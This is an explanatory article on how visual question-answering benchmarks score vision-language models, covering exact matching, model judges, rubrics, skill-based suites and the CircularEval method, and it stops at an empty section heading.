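# What visual question-answering benchmarks measure, and the move from matching answers to scoring separate skills

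## How visual question-answering benchmarks are scored

Visual question answering is an artificial intelligence task in which a program receives an image and a question about it and must answer in words. Researchers compare programs on this task using benchmarks, which are fixed sets of images and questions with answers written in advance, called reference answers. A script or a grader scores each of the program's answers by comparing it with the reference answer, and the program's overall score is the average over all questions.

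Visual question-answering benchmarks now test vision-language models, which *Building and better understanding vision-language models* (Laurençon, Marafioti and colleagues, 2024) defines as models that take images and texts as inputs and output texts. Most of the models it describes join an existing image encoder to an existing language model. The encoder turns the picture into a sequence of numerical vectors, and a connecting layer converts those vectors into the form that the language model uses for words. The language model then processes the picture and question together and produces its answer piece by piece. The current version of *A Survey of State of the Art Large Vision Language Models* (2025) reports that the strongest recent families instead train a single network on text, images, audio and video from the start. The output is still mainly text, so a benchmark needs a way to judge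 whether that text is right.

### The parts of an item

Much of the later work follows the dataset introduced in *VQA* (Agrawal, Lu and colleagues, 2015). Crowdworkers wrote three questions about each of 204,721 photographs of everyday scenes. The instructions described a smart robot that could already recognise objects, places and facial expressions, and asked for a question that would stump the robot but that any person could answer from the picture. Ten other people then answered each question with "a brief phrase and not a complete sentence". Each item consists of one image, one question and ten reference answers, and 89.32% of those answers are a single word. Such short answers made automatic grading feasible. Image captions were harder to grade because a picture has many good captions, and no automatic measure ranked them reliably.

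Many later benchmarks store only one reference answer. *MMBench* (Liu, Duan and colleagues, 2024) defines an item as a question, an image, two to four choices, and the correct choice.

### The VQA accuracy formula

Agrawal and colleagues graded a free answer by counting how many of the ten annotators had given it:

$$\text{accuracy} = \min\left(\frac{n}{3},\, 1\right)$$

where n is the number of annotators whose answer matches the model's. Three matches earn full credit. Before the comparison a script tidies both texts, and VQA's *Results Format Overview* lists the steps: it puts everything in lower case, deletes articles and stray full stops, converts number words to digits, restores missing apostrophes and replaces most other punctuation with spaces. After that the two strings have to be identical. This is exact-match scoring.

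Suppose an item shows a man on a bicycle and asks what he is riding. Eight annotators wrote "bicycle" and two wrote "bike". A model that answers "bicycle" gets min(8/3, 1) = 1. A model that answers "bike" gets min(2/3, 1), or about 0.67, even though the answer is equally correct. "A bicycle" also gets 1, because the script removes the article. "Mountain bike" and "He is riding a bicycle" both get 0.

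The official script computes the score ten times, leaving out a different annotator each time, and averages the results. This makes machine scores comparable with human ones, because a human annotator has only nine others to agree with. For "bike", eight of the ten rounds include both matching annotators and give 2/3, while the other two include only one and give 1/3, so the average is 0.6. Similarly, an answer that matches one annotator scores 0.3, one that matches three scores 0.9, and one that matches four or more scores 1.

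The formula doesn't take meaning into account, so it gives partial credit to contradictory answers in the same way as synonyms. Kafle and Kanan (2016), in *Visual Question Answering*, pointed out that if eight annotators say "yes" and two say "no", a model that answers "no" scores 0.67. In more than 13% of the yes/no questions they examined, both answers had enough support for full marks. As a result, a program that answers "yes" to every yes/no question scores about 71% on them, although "yes" is the majority answer only 58% of the time.

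The formula also sets a ceiling below 100%. Kafle and Kanan show a photograph of a dog at its food bowl with the question "Where is the dog?". The annotators offered "feeding station", "by his food", "inside", "floor" and several more, but only "on floor" occurred twice, so no reply can earn full credit. Human annotators themselves score 83.3% on the whole dataset, with more than 95% on yes/no questions and about 73% on questions whose answer is neither yes/no nor a number. Agrawal and colleagues tentatively attribute the gap to exact matching, which ignores synonyms and plurals.

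They had considered and rejected softer measures. Scores based on word vectors, which rate two words as similar when they occur in similar contexts, tend to group "left" with "right", but that distinction is the one that matters in a question about position. Another candidate, Wu-Palmer similarity, rates two words by how close they are in a hierarchy of concepts. Kafle and Kanan found that it gives "black" a score of 0.91 out of 1 when the right answer is "white".

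### Answer formats and chance levels

Benchmarks now use four main answer formats. They differ in how much a grader has to interpret and in the chance level, which is the expected score from random guessing.

| Format | Usual grading | Chance level |
|---|---|---|
| Short free answer | A script compares the tidied text with the reference answers | Close to zero for a random word |
| Yes/no | A script looks for "yes" or "no" | 50% |
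| Multiple choice with N options | A script looks for the chosen letter | 1/N, so 25% with four options |
| Long free answer | A person or another model compares it with a reference, or rates it directly | No fixed value |

Chance level is a weaker guide than the table suggests, because a program doesn't have to guess at random. In the 2015 dataset, a program that answers "yes" to every question, without processing the image or the question, scores 29.66% on free answers. *MME* (2023), a yes/no benchmark, guards against this by asking two questions about each image, one with the answer "yes" and one with the answer "no". It also reports a second score, which counts an image only if both answers are right. Random guessing would get 25% on this second score. A program that always says "yes" gets 50% on the ordinary score and 0% on the second.

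Models can answer multiple-choice questions correctly by guessing. *DatBench* (2026), from the data-curation company DatologyAI, gives the probability that at least one of M random guesses picks the right option among N as 1 − (1 − 1/N)^M, which is 76% for four options and five guesses. So if researchers sample a model several times, or test several models, and call an item solvable when any attempt succeeds, most four-option items will count as solvable even if the models guess at random. Liu and colleagues instead repeat each question with the options rotated and give credit only if the model chooses correctly every time, which reduces the chance of passing a four-option item by guessing to 1 in 256.

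A scoring script must also find the model's choice in its reply, and benchmarks handle this differently. *MMMU* (2023), a set of college-level exam questions, searches the reply for phrases that state a conclusion. If it finds no valid answer to a multiple-choice question, it picks an option at random, so a model that produced only gibberish would still score at chance on those questions. *MMBU* (2026), a biomedical benchmark, marks an unreadable reply to a closed question wrong. *SEED-Bench* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2023) avoids the search by computing the probability the model assigns to each option as a continuation and taking the most probable one as its answer. The same model could therefore get three different scores under these three methods.

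Long free-form answers cannot be scored by string comparison, so they need human graders or a model judge, which is a language or vision-language model that grades another model's answers. In *MMBU*, the judge receives the model's response and the reference answer, with instructions to check for negation, left versus right, severity and diagnostic precision. The reference answer is still fixed, but the score now depends on how the judge interprets the two texts.

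Current benchmarks often mix formats. *Can MLLMs Reason Beyond Language?* (2026) combines multiple-choice and fill-in questions, which a script grades, with open questions, which a model judge grades against a reference. In other questions, the model must draw boxes around objects, and a box counts as correct if its overlap with the reference box is more than half of the total area the two boxes cover. The benchmark reports all of these results as "accuracy", so one percentage can combine different kinds of agreement.

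### The critique

Liu and colleagues make two criticisms of the older benchmarks. The first, which they call "False Negative Issues", is that most existing metrics require an exact match, so an answer of "bicycle" is marked wrong if the reference is "bike". This criticism fully applies when there is a single reference answer, but it is somewhat overstated for the 2015 formula, which gives "bicycle" some credit if at least one of ten annotators wrote it.

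In conference slides for the same benchmark, Liu, Duan and colleagues (2024) gave a harder case. The task is to identify a book's genre from its cover, and the reference answer is "Arts & Photography". OpenAI's GPT-4V replied that it was likely a photography or travel book, and that one could classify it as travel photography, cultural exploration or a photographic essay. Exact matching scores this answer zero. Most people would probably accept it, though a strict grader might object that the model named three genres instead of one.

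Model developers made the same complaint in *What matters when building vision-language models?* (2024). They wrote that the metric for open-ended questions marks "large" wrong when the reference is "big", and also rejects wordier versions of a right answer. After reading outputs by hand, they judged that two models five points apart on VQAv2, the 2017 successor to the original dataset, would be barely distinguishable. They were less worried about benchmarks that ask a model to find text in the image, because there is usually only one way to write the answer.

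Exact matching suited the systems of 2015 better than it suits models that write their answers freely. The best model that Agrawal and colleagues built selected its answer from the 1,000 most frequent ones in the dataset, so its answers were always in the annotators' format. A model that writes freely can give a correct answer and still lose the mark because its wording differs from the annotators'.

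The second part of the complaint, "Lacking Finegrained Analysis", is that an average score hides differences between a model's skills. Liu and colleagues wrote that existing datasets measure performance on particular tasks while "offering limited insights into the fine-grained capabilities" of the models, so a developer cannot tell from the score what to improve. Kafle and Kanan (2017) made a similar point before vision-language models, in *An Analysis of Visual Question Answering Algorithms*. They observed that annotators ask some kinds of question far more often than others, and that a plain average weights each kind by its frequency. On the original dataset, a 15% improvement on questions that begin with "Is" or "Are" raises the overall score by more than five points, while answering every "Why" and "Where" question correctly raises it by only 4.1, which gives developers who want a higher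 score more reason to work on the "Is" and "Are" questions.

One proposal was to sort questions into 12 types, score each type separately, and average the type scores so that rare types count as much as common ones. One version of the overall score used the harmonic mean, which drops sharply when any single type score is low. A system that scores 90% on one type and 10% on another has an ordinary mean of 50% but a harmonic mean of 18%. Capability suites, which are benchmarks that sort questions by skill and report a score for each, later applied the same idea on a larger scale.

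Many of those suites, including *MMBench*, switched to multiple choice to avoid the false negatives, so that a model isn't marked wrong for answering "bike" when the expected answer is "bicycle". Kafle and Kanan had already objected in 2016 that multiple choice lets a system "peek at the correct answer". *DatBench* repeats the objection a decade later and adds that people seldom give these models a list of options in ordinary use, and that models reach top scores on multiple-choice tests early.

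### The case for fixed references

Li and colleagues defend scoring against a stored correct option because it needs no human or GPT model to grade answers, and using either makes evaluation slower and more subjective. In *MME-Survey*, Fu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) rank human grading as the most expensive method, followed by model judges and then scripts. They credit fixed rules with saving time, reducing bias and keeping results consistent across evaluations. The expense matters because developers test a model after each experiment, and most research groups cannot afford a fresh panel of graders each time.

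Repeatability is a separate and probably stronger argument. Two laboratories that run the same script on the same outputs get the same score, but two panels of human graders may not. *A Survey of State of the Art Large Vision Language Models* reports that model judges agree with people better than other automatic methods do, but give inconsistent results when their developers update them or the wording of the instructions changes. Last year's score may therefore not be comparable with today's, even if the model under test is the same. Liu and colleagues accept much of this. They object to exact matching but did not adopt human grading, which they describe as biased, expensive and hard to reproduce.

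Neither argument shows that the grades are right. A script that wrongly rejects "bicycle" will reject it every time. Such errors are unlikely to lower all models' scores equally, so they can distort a ranking. Exact matching can penalize a model that answers in sentences far more than an equally capable model that usually gives one-word answers, so part of the gap between their scores reflects style. Some defenders also concede that their format loses information. *OVO-S-Bench* (2026), a multiple-choice test of spatial understanding, keeps the format because its scores are deterministic and reproducible, but notes that it compresses partial knowledge into a single letter.

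### Three separate questions

Critics and defenders often argue about different questions. One is whether the grade is correct, such as whether "mountain bike" deserved a zero in the example of the man on the bicycle. Answering it requires comparing the benchmark's grades with those that careful people would give.

A correct answer does not show that the model used the image. Agrawal and colleagues noted that a model can answer "What color is the banana?" with "yellow" from the question alone. The answer and the grade are both correct, but the item has not tested the model's vision.

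Even if every grade is right and every answer came from the picture, an average over counting, colour naming and reading signs may not show a developer which of these the model does badly. The average also doesn't establish that the model would help a blind person with a photograph of a medicine label, although helping visually impaired people was one of the purposes for which Agrawal and colleagues proposed the task. A better judge can correct the grading, but models may still answer without using the picture, and the score may still not show what they do badly or whether they are useful. Sorting the questions by skill doesn't fix items that a model can answer without the picture.

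## Automatic scores checked against human judgement

A direct way to test an automatic grade is to compare it with people's grades for the same answers. Mañas, Krojer and Agrawal (2023), in *Improving Automatic VQA Evaluation Using Large Language Models*, did this for about 22,000 answers to questions from three benchmarks. VQAv2 has ten reference answers per question, VG-QA has one, and OK-VQA's questions require outside knowledge. Two models, BLIP-2 and PromptCap, produced free-form answers. The other answers came from two copies of an older model, BLIP, that had been fine-tuned, or trained further, on a smaller set of short benchmark answers.

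Five crowdworkers marked each answer correct or incorrect. They saw the image and the question but not the reference answers, so their wording could not influence the workers. An answer earned 1 point if at least four workers accepted it, half a point if two or three did, and no points otherwise.

### What exact matching rejects

Exact matching errs mostly by rejecting good answers. In 3,601 cases, about 16% of the total, at least four of the five workers accepted an answer that scored below 0.5 on the VQA accuracy formula. Answers that people rejected scored above 0.5 in only 379 cases, or less than 2%.

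Mañas and colleagues read 400 of the wrongly rejected answers and sorted them by cause, sometimes assigning more than one. The most common cause, at 34%, was that the question had several good answers. For example, people asked what the sticks in a picture are for may say "balance" or "pushing". In 28% of cases, the answer differed from the references in detail or length, such as "on the right" instead of "right". Synonyms such as "no entry" and "do not enter" accounted for 21%, and vague questions or evasive replies, such as "many" for the number of sheep, accounted for 18%. In 8% of cases, the researchers thought the crowdworkers had been wrong to accept the answer. A longer list of synonyms would therefore leave most of the problem in place, although synonyms such as "bicycle" and "bike" are what critics usually cite.

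### The answer-format effect

Figures from Laurençon and colleagues suggest that marking correct answers wrong distorts rankings. On VQAv2, Google's Gemini 1.0 Ultra scored 77.8 and OpenAI's GPT-4V scored 77.2, although both were instructed to answer briefly. MM1-3B-Chat, with about 3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), scored 82.0, and moondream2, with 1.9 billion, scored 79.4. Both small models had seen some VQAv2 examples in fine-tuning. Those examples teach a model how the annotators usually phrase answers, such as keeping them to one or two words, and which of several possible words they tend to choose.

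The comparison isn't controlled. Fine-tuning on VQAv2 also gives a model practice with the same kinds of photographs and questions, so some of the small models' lead may reflect real skill at the task. To separate that skill from familiarity with the expected phrasing, someone would have to regrade the same outputs without regard to wording.

*Towards Flexible Evaluation for Generative Visual Question Answering* (Ji, Si and colleagues, 2024) scored several models on A-OKVQA, a benchmark of questions that need outside knowledge, using both the usual string matching and a program trained to compare meanings. LXMERT, an older and much smaller model fine-tuned on VQAv2, scored 37.3 by string matching, against 3.6 for LLaVA-7b and 0.0 for mPLUG-Owl. mPLUG-Owl always replied in full sentences, so none of its replies could match. The trained program gave LXMERT 67.9, mPLUG-Owl 69.1 and LLaVA-7b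 72.3. The program is an imperfect grader, and a one-point difference between two models means little, but mPLUG-Owl's zero was plainly due to the format of its replies.

One possible remedy is to show the model a few sample answers before the test. Laurençon and colleagues consider this less effective than training on the benchmark's own examples, and noted in 2024 that evaluators were not using it for models trained to follow instructions. Ji and colleagues add that some models imitate samples better than others, so the score would still partly measure imitation rather than understanding of the picture.

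### How a model judge grades an answer

A model judge removes the need for identical wording. The version that Mañas and colleagues built uses a language model that never receives the image, and it works as follows:

1. A script discards rare reference answers, meaning those that occur less than a quarter as often as the most frequent one.
2. It assembles a prompt that contains a description of the grading task, eight worked examples, the question, the remaining reference answers and the answer to be graded.
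3. The judge writes a short reason and then a rating: 1 for incorrect, 2 for ambiguous or incomplete, 3 for correct.
4. The script converts the rating r into a score of (r − 1)/2, so the possible scores are 0, 0.5 and 1.

One VQAv2 question asks what kind of ecological system a photograph shows. The annotators had written "water", "lake", "tropical" and "lush", among other things, and BLIP-2 answered "aquatic". Exact matching gives this answer zero. The judge, OpenAI's GPT-3.5, wrote that "aquatic" was synonymous with "water" and "lake" and rated the answer 3, which counts as a full score.

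The same judge accepted "sink" as an answer to "What is this kind of sink called?", although the reply only repeats a word from the question. Exact matching would have rejected it. The judge's prompt had included a worked example of this mistake, in which "fruit" was an incorrect answer to a question about the type of fruit in a picture.

Answers can usually be graded without the image, because the people who wrote the reference answers had already looked at it. When the researchers checked 100 answers by hand, they needed the image to grade only 12.

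Recent benchmarks usually try exact matching first and send only the answers that fail to a judge, which saves money. For those answers, *Beyond Entity Recognition* (2026) takes a majority vote among three judges from different developers. *SIEVES* (2026), a study of when a model should decline to answer, compares the answer with each reference in turn and stops at the first match. Its instructions include an example in which "blue pullover" is correct for the reference "sweater" because the reference doesn't mention a colour. A judge that followed this example literally and had no image would also accept "red pullover" when the pullover is blue.

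### How closely judges agree with people

Mañas and colleagues measured agreement with Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 when two sets of scores rank the answers identically and 0 when the rankings are unrelated. The overall figures are averages over nine combinations of model and benchmark.

| Answers graded | Exact matching | GPT-3.5 judge |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0.60 | 0.69 |
| Yes/no questions | 0.91 | 0.88 |
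| Other questions | 0.57 | 0.66 |
| BLIP-2 on VQAv2 (ten references) | 0.72 | 0.74 |
| BLIP-2 on VG-QA (one reference) | 0.41 | 0.60 |

Most of the judge's advantage comes from questions with a single reference answer. With ten references, a correct answer is more likely to match one exactly, and the gap nearly closes. Exact matching was slightly better on yes/no questions. The references for 38% of those questions included both "yes" and "no", which made the judge's ratings less reliable. The crowdworkers also disagreed with each other fairly often. Their agreement was 0.62 on Krippendorff's alpha, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, so even an ideal grader could not have matched their ratings exactly.

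On OK-VQA, exact matching and the judge ranked the models in the same order, but the judge's scores for BLIP-2 and PromptCap were closer together. The researchers recommended exact matching, which is cheap to run, for daily development and the judge for final comparisons.

The 2024 study was much less favourable to model judges. Ji and colleagues collected replies from five models on four benchmarks and removed every reply that matched its reference exactly. Three annotators rated how close each remaining reply was in meaning to the reference, on a scale from 0 to 10. The researchers also reworded the answers, for example by turning single words into sentences, to test whether a grader's scores would stay stable. ChatGPT's ratings had a rank correlation of only 0.20 with the human ratings, while the best version of the researchers' own program reached 0.58. The program converts the reply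 and the reference into numerical vectors and measures the angle between them. It was trained to place pairs such as synonyms close together and pairs such as antonyms far apart.

The two studies disagree less than it appears from their figures. Exact matches are easy to grade, so any grader will do worse without them. A scale from 0 to 10 also requires finer distinctions than a choice between right and wrong, and ChatGPT used a different prompt.

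Both are now out of date, since no laboratory would choose GPT-3.5 as a judge today. *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation* (July 2025) found that, given a reference answer, even the small model Qwen3-4B agreed with a human grader on text-only questions about as well as a second human did. *VISTAQA* (Nasr Azadani, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared automatic scores with human judgements on 250 free-form answers to visual questions. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 agreed with people on 93.2% of them. Exact matching rejected every answer, so it agreed only on the 52.0% that people had marked wrong.

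Such percentages need a correction, because two graders who mark at random will still agree some of the time. Cohen's kappa makes it:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

where $p_o$ is the observed share of agreement and $p_e$ is the share expected by chance, given how often each grader says "correct". In the VISTAQA sample, exact matching has a kappa of 0, GPT-5.4 has 0.864, and Qwen2.5-14B, a much smaller judge, has 0.840.

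The largest of the recent audits is in *VisualNeedle* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of tiny details in crowded scenes. Its grading procedure tries exact matching first and then uses Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, which is also given the image. Reviewers checked 1,800 of the grades and agreed with 96.4% of them. About 50% agreement would be expected by chance, so kappa, which corrects for chance, is 0.93. The procedure correctly accepted a book title in Chinese when the reference answer was the English "One Hundred Years of Solitude", but wrongly accepted "a Hello Kitty doll" when the reference was "Cat".

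Of the 64 disagreements, 61 were answers that the procedure accepted and people did not. Five of the six audited runs scored 3 to 4.7 points lower under human grading, and the sixth didn't change. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), which tests models on legally grounded tasks such as identifying signs, found the opposite kind of error. In a sample of about 50 answers, a judge instructed to test for equivalence rejected 17 that a human accepted, and accepted none that the human rejected. The rejected answers had the right general category but not the specific wording of the reference. A judge with strict enough instructions can therefore reject acceptable answers because of their wording, as exact matching does, and an overall agreement figure doesn't show whether the judge is too strict or too lenient.

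Agreement also varies with the subject. In *Verification Mirage* (2026), a study of medical images, an expert agreed with a text-only judge on 98 of 100 answers. *LogiScope-VQA* (2026) reports agreement of a little over 87% on 100 open-ended questions about hazards in warehouses and other industrial sites. A difference of a few points could be chance in samples this small, but the 11-point gap probably arises because the industrial answers are harder to grade.

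### Objections to model judges

One objection to model judges is that they don't always follow the reference answer. In *Judging Against the Reference*, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026) replaced the correct reference answers to text questions with wrong ones and asked judges to grade by the new references. On a set of science questions, GPT-4o's grading accuracy fell from 98.5% to 49.8%, mostly because it rejected replies that matched the new references. GPT-5's accuracy never fell by more than 3 points, so the problem is smaller in stronger models. It could still matter for pictures of unusual things, such as an animal with three legs, where the right answer contradicts what a model has learned about the world.

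Showing the judge the image creates its own problems. *Mitigating Perceptual Judgment Bias in Multimodal LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) separates two kinds of failure. Sometimes the judge misreads the picture. In other cases it answers the visual question correctly when asked directly, but still fails to mark down a reply that contradicts the picture. *It's Not What the Image Shows* (2026) reports that attaching an image changed about 15% of the labels that 13 judges gave to sentences, and that a misleading image changed nearly as many as a fitting one. Agreement with people stayed at about 54% because the changes for the better and for the worse cancelled out, so this instability would not show up in a benchmark that reports only overall agreement.

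Judges also respond to features of a reply that are unrelated to whether it is correct. According to *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges* (2026), adding a plausible explanation shifts the verdict even when the image, question and answer stay the same. *When Vision-Language Models Judge Without Seeing* (2026) describes how judges prefer more informative replies to correct ones. In *MM-JudgeBias*, Lee, Park and Im (2026) tested 26 models as judges by making controlled changes to questions, images and replies. Many graded unreliably when evidence was missing or mismatched, and changed their verdicts after edits that should have made no difference.

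These biases can affect scores most when replies are long. In *How Do VLMs Behave When Blind or Misled?* (2026), GPT-4o graded four models' descriptions of scientific figures and ranked the models as people did, except for swapping one adjacent pair. But it caught only 7% of the invented content that human annotators had marked. A short answer compared with a short reference is less likely to sway the judge, provided that the judge receives only the answer. Chen and colleagues give their judge the full reply, which may partly explain its leniency.

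These audits give weaker support to two other worries, that judges favour their own answers and that they grade inconsistently. Chen and colleagues found no sign of favouritism in Gemini 3.1 Pro, since reviewers agreed with its grades on its own two runs at least as often as on the other four. The judge in *LogiScope-VQA* graded each of the 100 answers three times and repeated its verdict more than 93% of the time. That is consistent enough for an average over many answers, though some individual grades remain unstable.

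### Narrow criteria for each question

One response to these objections is to leave the judge less to decide. *KOFFVQA* (Kim and Jung, 2025) provides a rubric, or list of weighted criteria, for each of its 275 Korean questions. Each rubric gives up to 10 points for things that an answer either contains or lacks. For a photograph of a castle with a moat, the question is what the water is for and why. An answer gets 7 points for saying that the water keeps enemies out and 3 for giving the water's position around the castle as the reason. The judge is a language model that receives the rubric and the answer but not the image.

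To test the method, the researchers took one reply to each question and had judges grade the whole set five times with the rubrics and five times with a written reference answer instead. GPT-4o's scores for the same reply had an average standard deviation of 0.17 points out of 10 with rubrics and 0.46 with reference answers. For Gemini 2.0 Flash, the figures were 0.13 and 0.48. Scores vary more with reference answers partly because the judge has to decide how many points a half-right reply deserves. Rubrics would probably reduce the variation less for a judge that only marks replies "correct" or "incorrect".

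People then graded the same replies with the same rubrics. GPT-4o's scores matched theirs in 95.8% of cases, Gemini 2.0 Flash's in 93.0%, and those of Gemma 2 9B, a model small enough to run on a local machine, in 89.3%. When GPT-4o also received the image, its agreement with the human graders fell to 92.9%. In one case, the reply said that the middle door in a photograph was blue, as the rubric required. GPT-4o with the image identified the door as green and withheld 4 points, although its instructions were to grade by the rubric alone.

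Even with a rubric, judge models sometimes replaced its criteria with their own assessment. Kim and Jung reviewed 28 errors by GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash and found that in 12 of them the judge overrode a written criterion. Ambiguous wording caused 4, and the other 12 had no apparent cause.

The agreement figures are also somewhat inflated, because while building the benchmark the researchers rewrote the criteria for questions their judge graded badly, or dropped those questions. Since the human graders used the same rubrics, their agreement shows that the judge applied the criteria properly, not that they were the right criteria. People also have to write the criteria by hand, which is feasible for 275 questions but expensive for the hundreds of thousands in the older datasets.

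### Correct grades and use of the image

None of these comparisons shows whether a model needed the image. In *Verification Mirage*, the judge and the expert both compared the model's answer with the reference. Their 98% agreement could have been just as high if the models had answered without the images, and neither grader could correct a wrong reference answer.

Nasr Azadani and colleagues tried to test for guessing by requiring systems to outline the part of the image that supports their answer. Several systems correctly answered that some stained-glass windows were circular but outlined irrelevant parts of the picture. This suggests that they guessed but doesn't prove it. In some of the systems, a separate program drew the outline from a text description, so the mistake may have come from that step.

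Chen and colleagues reran their benchmark without the images, and all nine models scored below 10%. The best model scored 56% when it had the image and could zoom in, so most of its correct answers must have depended on the image.

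## Test suites that score separate skills

Building a capability suite involves choosing a list of skills, writing or collecting questions for each, and settling on an answer format. The suite reports a separate score for each skill, such as 85% on recognising colours and 40% on reading charts, instead of a single average.

*MMBench* divides perception and reasoning into six groups, and those into 20 abilities, including "image emotion", "attribute comparison" and "future prediction". Liu and colleagues compiled 10 to 20 sample questions for each ability, and student volunteers then expanded each set, guided by a definition of the ability. More than 80% of the material came from the internet. The remaining images came from public datasets, and their supplement indicates that some of the questions about those images did too.

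The researchers then screened the questions by testing language models on each one without its image and vision-language models on each one with it. A person inspected any question that most of the language models answered correctly, or that every vision-language model got wrong, and discarded it if it was faulty. The finished suite has 3,217 questions, with between 125 and 246 for each ability. The researchers published the answers to 40% of them and kept the rest on a server, where developers submit their models' replies for scoring.

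### Four designs from 2023

*MMBench* was one of several suites released in the summer of 2023. *MME* uses yes/no questions, *SEED-Bench* has far more questions than the others, and *MM-Vet* (Yu, Yang and colleagues, 2023) tests skills in combination.

| Suite | Skills | Questions | Questions per skill | Format and grading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *MME* | 14 | 2,374 | 40 to 400 | Two yes/no questions per image |
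| *MMBench* | 20 | 3,217 | 125 to 246 | Two to four options, repeated with the options rotated |
| *SEED-Bench* | 12 | 19,242 | 85 to 4,649 | Four options; the one the model finds most probable is its answer |
| *MM-Vet* | 6, in 16 combinations | 218 | Most questions count towards several skills | Free answers, which GPT-4 grades from 0 to 1 |

Published counts for these suites don't always agree. The subtask image counts in *MME* add up to 1,187, or 2,374 questions at two per image. Li and colleagues' *SEED-Bench* puts *MME* at 2,194 questions in a comparison table and 2,914 in the text. It puts *MMBench* at 2,974, which was that suite's size in mid-2023.

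*MME* has 14 subtasks. Ten test perception, such as recognising colour, position and film posters, and four test cognition, such as arithmetic and translating Chinese text in a picture. A subtask's score is the percentage accuracy on single questions plus the percentage accuracy on question pairs, so the maximum is 200.

Every subtask in *MME* has equal weight in the total, whether it has 20 images or 200, so one odd result can greatly change a model's ranking. GPT-4V scored 0 out of 200 on recognising celebrities. A model that knew no celebrities would still get about half of the yes/no questions right, so the zero almost certainly reflects refusals to identify people. Liu and colleagues saw the same behaviour on *MMBench*, where 74% of the questions that GPT-4V declined were about celebrities. GPT-4V came tenth in perception on *MME* with 1,409 points, but would have come second if it had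 matched the best celebrity score of 179. The problem is obvious from the separate scores but not from the total.

Many models tested on *MMBench* replied in their own words instead of giving the requested letter. A script first looks for a letter, and if it finds none, GPT-4 matches the reply to one of the options. Liu and colleagues checked about 420 replies that the script couldn't handle, and GPT-4 chose the same option as a person for 91.5% of them. This matching step raised the accuracy of VisualGLM-6B, a small open model, from 39.9% to 63.1% on single attempts. Without it, scores would have depended on following the answer format as much as on any of the 20 abilities the suite tests.

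Li and colleagues got so many more questions by having language models write most of them. Other programs converted each photograph into text: captions, a list of objects with their positions and attributes, and any writing in the picture. ChatGPT or GPT-4 then used this text to write questions, each with one right and three wrong options. The researchers dropped the 5.52% of questions that three language models all answered correctly without the image. Annotators chose the correct option for each remaining question, assigned it to a skill, and threw out any question with no single right answer. Nine of the 12 skills concern still images. The other three concern video, and the correct answers to their questions came from existing human annotations.

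This method is inexpensive, but the number of questions for each skill depends on what the programs can extract from a picture, and the counts ended up very uneven. Locating objects has 4,649 questions and reading text has 85. Overall accuracy is the share of all questions answered correctly, so object location determines nearly a quarter of it and reading text less than half a percent. Kafle and Kanan had objected to this kind of weighting in the older datasets.

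Skill scores based on few questions are also imprecise. If a model gets about half the questions right, the 95% margin of error is roughly 1.4 points with 4,649 questions, 9 points with 125, and 11 points with 85. Li and colleagues criticised *MME* and *MMBench* as too small to give stable results, but their own score for reading text is less precise than any ability score in *MMBench*. They reported that nearly all the models scored below 40% on reading text. This general weakness is probably real, but a five-point gap between two of those models could easily be due to chance.

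*MM-Vet* is smaller still, with 218 questions about 200 images, because it was designed to test how models combine skills. Yu and colleagues argued that practical tasks need several skills at once, and they defined six: recognition, knowledge, reading text, spatial awareness, language generation and maths. One picture shows three children at a board, and the question is what the girl on the right will write. To answer it, a model has to identify the girl, work out which child is on the right, read the sum and calculate the result.

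GPT-4 grades the answers in steps of 0.1, guided by seven worked examples. In one of these, an equation has two solutions, and an answer that gives only one of them earns 0.5. The researchers compared its grades with human grades for 138 of one system's replies. The average difference was 0.04, compared with 0.27 for a script that matched keywords. The score for a skill c is the average grade over all the questions that need it:

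$$S_c = \frac{1}{N_c}\sum_{i \in C} s_i \times 100\%$$

where C is the set of those questions, $N_c$ is their number and $s_i$ is the grade for question i. The question about the girl at the board counts towards four skills. A model that can do the sum but misreads the numbers therefore loses marks in maths as well as in reading. To separate the two, Yu and colleagues also report a score for each combination of skills, but some combinations have very few questions. On those that need recognition, knowledge and spatial awareness together, every system in their main table scored exactly 0 or 50, so there were probably only two.

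### CircularEval

Besides guessing, many models favour certain letters in multiple-choice questions. One model that Liu and colleagues tested chose B in about 42% of its replies, although B was correct only 26% of the time. Under their remedy, CircularEval, the model answers each question once for every option, with the options shifted by one place each time, and gets credit only if all its answers are correct.

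| Pass | A | B | C | D | Correct letter | Model's choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 | A | A |
| 2 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 4 | D | D |
| 3 | 2 | 1 | 4 | 3 | C | B |
| 4 | 1 | 4 | 3 | 2 | B | B |

The model answers correctly on three of the four passes but chooses "1" on the third, so it scores zero for the question. In practice, the evaluation stops at the first mistake and skips the fourth pass, so the best models take the most passes to test.

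A model that guesses independently among N options has a 1/N chance on each pass and must succeed N times:

$$P(\text{credit}) = \left(\frac{1}{N}\right)^N$$

With four options, the chance of passing by guessing falls from 1/4 to 1/256. With three it falls from 1/3 to 1/27, but with two it falls only from 1/2 to 1/4, so the method protects much less against guessing on the two-option questions in *MMBench*.

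A model that always picks "A" scores zero whatever the number of options. The correct answer occupies each position exactly once, so "A" is right on one pass and wrong on the others. But the method doesn't detect a model that relies on the wording of the options. A model that always picks the longest option picks the same text on every pass and gets credit whenever that text is correct.

On the public part of *MMBench*, switching from one attempt to CircularEval lowered every model's accuracy, but by very different amounts. OpenFlamingo v2 fell from 36.7% to 2.6%. Four independent attempts, each with a 36.7% chance of success, would all succeed about 1.8% of the time, so the model was doing little more than guessing. By the same calculation, InternLM-XComposer2 would have fallen from 83.8% to 49%, but it fell only to 79.1%, so most of its correct answers evidently didn't depend on the position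 of the right option.

The order of the leading models changed as well. On single attempts, GPT-4V and Alibaba's Qwen-VL-Max both scored 85.1%, slightly ahead of InternLM-XComposer2. Under CircularEval, InternLM-XComposer2 led with 79.1%, followed by Qwen-VL-Max with 76.4% and GPT-4V with 74.3%. The stricter score combines knowing the answer with giving it consistently, and a developer may care about these separately. The method is still used in *DatBench*, which converts multiple-choice questions into free-answer ones where it can and applies CircularEval to those that make no sense without options, such as questions that begin "Which of the following".

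### Comparing the skill lists

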